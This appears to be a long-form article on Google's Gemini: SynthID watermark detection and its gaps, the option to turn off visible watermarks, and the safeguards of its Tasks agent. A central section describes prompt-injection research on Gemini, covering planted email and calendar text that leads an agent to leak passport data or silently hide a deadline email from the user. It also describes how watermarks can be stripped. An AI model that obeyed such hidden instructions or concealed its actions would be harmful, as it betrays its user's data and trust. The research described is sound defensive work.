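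Google had already marked more than 20 billion items with SynthID when it added a SynthID check to the Gemini app in November 2025, according to TechRadar's *You can now ask the Gemini app if an image was made*. It also began attaching C2PA metadata to images from Nano Banana Pro, according to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. C2PA is an industry standard for recording where a file came from and how people have edited it. The record is easy to read, but a screenshot of the picture doesn't preserve it. SynthID is in the pixels, so it is more likely to survive.

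To check a picture, a user uploads it to the Gemini app and asks whether AI made it. The app looks for the SynthID pattern, and Gemini writes an answer that combines the result with its own reasoning about the picture. For video, the app scans both the sound and the images and reports which segments contain the pattern, according to Google. In May 2026 Google announced it was extending the checks to Search and Chrome, as ARY News' *Google SynthID AI watermarking expands to Chrome and Search* (2026) reported.

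A negative result doesn't show that an image is real, most often because another company's model may have made it. 9to5Google noted when the feature came out that Gemini couldn't be certain about images from ChatGPT because other tools didn't use the same mark. Briefly's *Gemini rolls out AI image detection, new Nano Banana* describes a test in which Gemini couldn't reliably identify ChatGPT's images, though it reasoned its way to the right answer a few times. Users may struggle to tell such a guess from a detected watermark, since Gemini presents both in the same confident prose.

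Checks on images from Google's own generators can also be inconclusive. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* gives two common reasons: the picture may be too simple to hold a watermark, or the edit may have been too small. The second is a problem because an edit that affects very few pixels, such as changing one word on a protester's sign, can matter a great deal.

Suppose a SynthID detector checks 1,000 suspicious pictures, of which 500 are genuine photographs, 100 come from Google's models and 400 come from models that don't use SynthID. If it finds the watermark in 90 of Google's 100, the other 910 pictures test negative, even though 410 of them (45%) are AI-generated. A positive result is much more informative if false alarms are rare, but it shows only that Google's AI made or edited some of the picture. The picture may still be a genuine photograph with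 a retouched background.

Google says that SynthID remains detectable when people crop or modify an image. To judge that claim, we would need detection rates for each kind of edit and the rate of false alarms on real photographs. Ordinary cropping is also an easier test than a deliberate attack. An attacker can have another model redraw the image, which may keep the scene but destroy the watermark.

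### The visible watermark as a papercut

Until August 2026, Google's generators also put a visible mark on what they made. When Woodward asked for complaints that July, removing the mark was among the ten most common requests. Later that month, Android Authority found signs that Google was working on a way to remove it. On 14 August, about five weeks after his first reply, Woodward announced a switch that turns the mark off for images, video and music. Thurrott's *Google Gemini Users Can Now Hide Watermarks on Their AI Generated Media* (2026) reproduces his post, which began "Papercut fixed".

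Woodward acknowledged a trade-off. "We're striking a balance here between creative control and safety," he wrote, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Lets You Turn Off Visible Watermarks In Gemini*. SynthID and the C2PA metadata stay in every file, and anyone can still ask Gemini or Search about an image. The switch for turning off visible watermarks doesn't appear in countries whose laws require them. Flow's help page already said that videos always carry a visible watermark in India, South Korea and Vietnam.

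There is a reasonable case for the change. A designer who pays for Gemini doesn't want a logo in the corner of a client's poster, and anyone who wants to deceive people could already crop the logo out. The Washington video also suggests that many viewers ignore it.

But the mark is a "papercut" only for the person making the picture. It helps the people who see the picture later, and they had little part in a poll of Gemini users on X. A fact-checker can upload a suspicious video and look for SynthID. Most people scrolling through a feed won't, because they would have to suspect the video first, and a mark in the corner could give them a reason to. The old mark also caught careless users who didn't crop it out, including whoever made the "No Kings" video.

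Neither kind of watermark helps the woman in the sari much. Everybody in the Reddit thread knew the picture was fake, since one of them had asked for it. A watermark could help her prove to an employer or a relative that it was fake, and a platform that scanned uploads for SynthID could find such pictures sooner. But both would happen after somebody had made the image, and probably after others had seen it.

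To protect her beforehand, Gemini would have to refuse the edit. Woodward kept a similar restriction in July, when he left the limits on images of celebrities in place despite users' requests to loosen them. Those limits are easier to apply because a model can recognise a famous face. To protect everyone else, Google would have to restrict the type of edit, for example by refusing to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph. Some people with innocent reasons for asking would complain.

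## Agents that act for the user: permissions, limits and errors

An agent can browse, make calls or buy things for the user, whereas an image generator only produces a picture. An agent's mistakes can therefore cost money or reach a stranger before the user notices them. Between December 2024 and November 2026, Google gave its Gemini agents access to a web browser, programmers' code, users' private data and, finally, a telephone and a payment card.

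### From Project Mariner to Tasks

Project Mariner, Labs' browser agent, worked by clicking, scrolling and typing. Google gave it to a small group of testers in December 2024, and to American subscribers to AI Ultra, its most expensive plan, in May 2025. Between those dates, Woodward described its limits to Sequoia Capital, including a ban on buying. The ban was crude, but it was easy to see what it prevented.

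Jules, a coding agent, moved from a test group to a public beta over the same period. It copies a project's code to a computer in Google's cloud, makes changes there and submits them for the developer's approval. Programmers already review each other's changes this way and can undo bad ones, but most tasks outside programming have no such routine.

Personal Intelligence followed in January 2026. It connects the Gemini app to a user's Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube history, much as Woodward had planned when his team was testing "pcontext". Google first offered it as a beta to American subscribers to its AI Pro and Ultra plans, with the feature off by default.

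Woodward's launch post was more specific about faults than his interviews had been. He warned that testing had not removed every mistake, and that Gemini might over-personalise its answers by connecting unrelated things. It could also miss changes in a user's life, such as a divorce. In his example, Gemini might conclude that someone with hundreds of photographs from a golf course loves golf, when they actually go there for their son. Users could correct Gemini in the chat or give the answer a thumbs-down.

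The golf mistake is harmless if Gemini only suggests a book, but it matters more once Gemini can also book lessons. Google moved in that direction in May 2026 with Gemini Spark, an agent that works around the clock.

Accounts differ on who got Spark first. Technopolis News' *Google widens Gemini Tasks access on its new Hydrogen model* (2026) describes a launch to selected testers, followed by American Ultra subscribers. 商傳媒's *Google日常AI代理更名Tasks 即日起開放免費使用* (2026), a Taiwanese article based on reporting by The Verge, says both Pro and Ultra subscribers could use it from May. Moon's *Google is expanding access to its Gemini Spark agentic AI assistant* (2026) reported in July that more users were getting it. This expansion fits a narrow launch slightly better, but doesn't settle who had access first.

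In October, Google renamed Spark and combined it with the main chat, as *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app* (Li, 2026) reported. From 13 October, Pro and Ultra subscribers in some countries could turn on the new tasks mode with one toggle. By then Gemini connected to more than 40 apps, according to *Gemini 4 Argon reaches Gemini app Pro and Ultra subscribers* (Riley, 2026), so a task could end with a grocery order or a restaurant booking.

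On 17 November, Woodward (2026) announced in the post *Put Gemini to work for you* that Tasks was now free in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India. He put the potential audience at hundreds of millions of people.

### A purchase and a phone call

Woodward's post used his own errands as examples, including buying a USB-C charger. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) summarises that example and the protections Google described. The user starts by switching the app from Chat to Task and typing a request.

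Google runs the task in a virtual machine, a simulated computer in one of its data centres. Each account has its own virtual machine, which the hardware keeps isolated from the others. This isolation limits the damage if Gemini opens a harmful page and keeps one user's task away from another user's data. It does much less to stop Gemini from misusing access the user has granted, because Gemini needs that access to do the task.

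Gemini then compares chargers on the web. Prompt-injection filters screen for text meant to give the agent orders, and Google's Safe Browsing service checks for dangerous websites. Gemini prompted Woodward for the wattage and colour he wanted. If a shop requires an account, Gemini can sign in to supported sites through Google's password manager, according to 商傳媒.

Google designed Gemini to pause before critical steps such as clicking "Buy". Steele (2026) reports in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* that it also needs a person's approval before it gives out payment or private account details. The user can set a hard spending cap at the start. The payment goes through the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by AI agents. On supported cards from American Express, Mastercard and Visa, a digital token replaces the card number and would be less useful to a thief. Google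 Wallet stores the receipt, and the buyer keeps the card's usual protections. Gemini also found Woodward a $10 discount code.

After the check-engine light came on in his minivan, Woodward asked Gemini to call the two nearest dealerships and book a service appointment for early on Friday. Gemini found them on Google Maps, called both at once and waited on hold. In under five minutes, it had booked an appointment and added it to his calendar. As safeguards, Gemini told the dealership straight away that it was an AI, and businesses can opt out of such calls.

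Calling works only in the United States, and not in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana or Nebraska, according to *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026).

Disclosure and the opt-out are meant to protect people who never chose to use Gemini, but the women in the altered photographs had no similar protection. Steele notes that Amazon has already blocked Meta's Muse assistant from shopping on its site and that United Airlines has announced restrictions on agents. A dealership that dislikes automated calls, however, may have to take one before it learns that it can opt out.

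Woodward warned in the post that Tasks would still make some mistakes despite extensive testing, and he asked users to report problems with a thumbs-down. He gave nearly the same warning and made the same request for Personal Intelligence in January, although Gemini could now make phone calls and pay. Rijo adds that the agent sometimes hands the final click back to the user. The warning would be more useful if it included rates, such as how often Gemini gets bookings wrong or how often people reject a purchase when it asks them to confirm.

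### Hidden instructions

Tasks had been free for less than three weeks by early December 2026, so the best evidence on its resistance to attack comes from tests of Gemini models. The main concern is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file and the agent follows them when it reads that material for its user.

Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why this works in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). In a simplified version of their notation, the model's output is *y* = *M*(*u*, *d*, *a*), where *u* is the user's request, *d* is private data and *a* is the attacker's text. The model receives all three as one stream of words, and it doesn't perfectly separate instructions it should obey from material it should only read. An attack succeeds if *y* contains a working command that sends *d* to the attacker.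 The attacker doesn't know *d* or the exact *u* in advance, so they look for a single text that succeeds in as many cases as possible.

The researchers set up two situations. In one, a user asked Gemini to summarise an email, and the planted text was meant to make it forward private information. In the other, the text was in a shared calendar event and was meant to make Gemini copy the information into the event's description. The researchers used three automated methods to write and improve the attacks, and tested each on 500 examples. In every setting, at least one method succeeded more than 70% of the time against a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences. An effective attack cost less than $10 to develop.

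Google responded partly by training the next model, Gemini 2.5, on such attacks. The team generated varied conversations, planted thousands of successful attacks in them, and paired each with an answer that ignored the planted text and did what the user asked. This cut the attacks' success rate by about 47% on average.

The average combines two very different results. When the private information was a passport number, the strongest method's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6% for email, but only from 100% to 94.6% for the calendar. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the model's resistance seems to have carried over only partly to a tool it hadn't been trained on. That is a concern for an agent that connects to more than 40 apps.

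Shi and colleagues ran these tests on the model without the filters and other protections in Google's products, so the figures don't measure how often an attack on an ordinary Gemini user would work. They do support the researchers' conclusion that training isn't enough and that Google also needs defences in the app and in the machines that run it. The filters, virtual machine and confirmation step in Tasks follow that advice.

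The study also shows that testing a new model with old attacks can make it look safer than it is. Attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers would have thought Gemini 2.5 fairly safe if they hadn't also developed new attacks against it.

Outsiders have also tested Gemini. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action. In nearly every scenario, the agent's final message to the user also had to give no sign of it. In one scenario, a marketing email contained instructions for the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its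 inbox summary, which would have looked normal to the user.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst of the 13 models, with 8.5% of attacks succeeding, compared with 0.5% for the best model, Claude Opus 4.5. Attackers in the contest could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not an estimate of what happens in daily use.

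Google's newer models appear to resist attacks much better. Google reported that attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 0.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon, its most capable model at release, according to Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026). But the free version of Tasks runs on a different model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The benchmark Gray Swan built from its competition also consists of stored attacks. If Google used that benchmark, new attacks might succeed more often, as they did against Gemini 2.5. Even at 0.7%, about one attack in 140 succeeds, and an attacker can send thousands of emails for almost nothing.

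### What a confirmation step catches

The pause before "Buy" lets the user catch errors that show on the screen. Woodward could see whether Gemini had picked the wrong colour or an overpriced charger, or whether it was about to buy something he hadn't asked for. The pause also protects against an attack, provided that the attack depends on a purchase and the user reads the details.

Reviewing the final screen won't catch earlier errors that don't show up there. For example, Gemini may have overlooked a cheaper charger or misread whether one works with a particular laptop. The spending cap has a similar gap, because Gemini can still waste $45 under a $50 cap.

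Some tasks never reach such a step. Woodward also asked Gemini to explain a surprising electricity bill of $389, and it attributed the bill to the heat pump, which was switching on at around 4 p.m., when power was expensive. If that diagnosis were wrong, he might reprogram the heating for nothing, without ever being asked to approve a purchase. Marking an email as read is also too minor for most people to want a warning, which made it useful in the competition.

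A successful attack could also affect the request for approval. If the model writes that request, hidden instructions might make it leave something out. Google can reduce this risk by having ordinary software copy the shop, item and price from the checkout page, so that the model can't misdescribe them.

Adding more confirmations only partly solves the problem. People who approve twenty harmless steps a day are likely to stop reading the requests, and each question reduces the time the agent saves. Woodward's other safeguard, the thumbs-down, depends on the user noticing that something went wrong, so it should work well for a missed appointment but badly for a concealed attack.

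### Why Google held back Argon

Seven weeks before Google made Tasks free, it restricted a different release on safety grounds. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the new model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September. At first, Google gave only vetted cybersecurity experts access, to keep the model away from hackers. "Safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach," he wrote, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*.

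Argon was very good at finding and fixing serious software flaws, and the same skill helps attackers exploit them. The first users came through Google's Fairwind Program and got a version without the usual limits on cybersecurity work, so that they could use it fully for defence. Kanchwala reports in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that Google planned to use their feedback to improve the safeguards before the public release. Google also gave the American government early access under a voluntary scheme.

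The two decisions make sense given who could do the harm. The typical Tasks user wants the errand to go well, and Google can ask that person to check the agent's work, so it limited what the agent could do without permission. A hacker using Argon would simply confirm an attack. The damage would also fall on others, such as a hospital or a bank, and a refund wouldn't undo it. Google therefore limited who could use Argon.

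The distinction isn't perfect, because an agent that follows a planted instruction can expose other people's messages as well as its user's. But an attacker would usually have to reach each victim's agent separately, and the user can disconnect apps or cancel a card.

Politics may also have played a part. Google announced the restriction a day after Pichai and other executives signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, and a few months after the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend two models. Because the decision was about a model, Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, announced it instead of Woodward. We therefore can't infer from it whether Woodward would hold back one of his own products for a similar reason.

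The restriction lasted 13 days, until Google released Argon on 13 October to developers and to Pro and Ultra subscribers, with safeguards against misuse. Riley reports that security teams that wanted it without the cybersecurity limits still had to apply to Fairwind. Thousands of Google employees had been using the model before the announcement, so outside testers weren't the first to try it, but two weeks is little time to find and fix weaknesses.

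Google took longer to release its agent, Spark. About six months passed between the first users getting access and Spark becoming free, and if Technopolis News is right about the launch, many paying subscribers also had to wait. The delay may have been due as much to cost as to caution, since an agent that works around the clock uses a lot of computing power.
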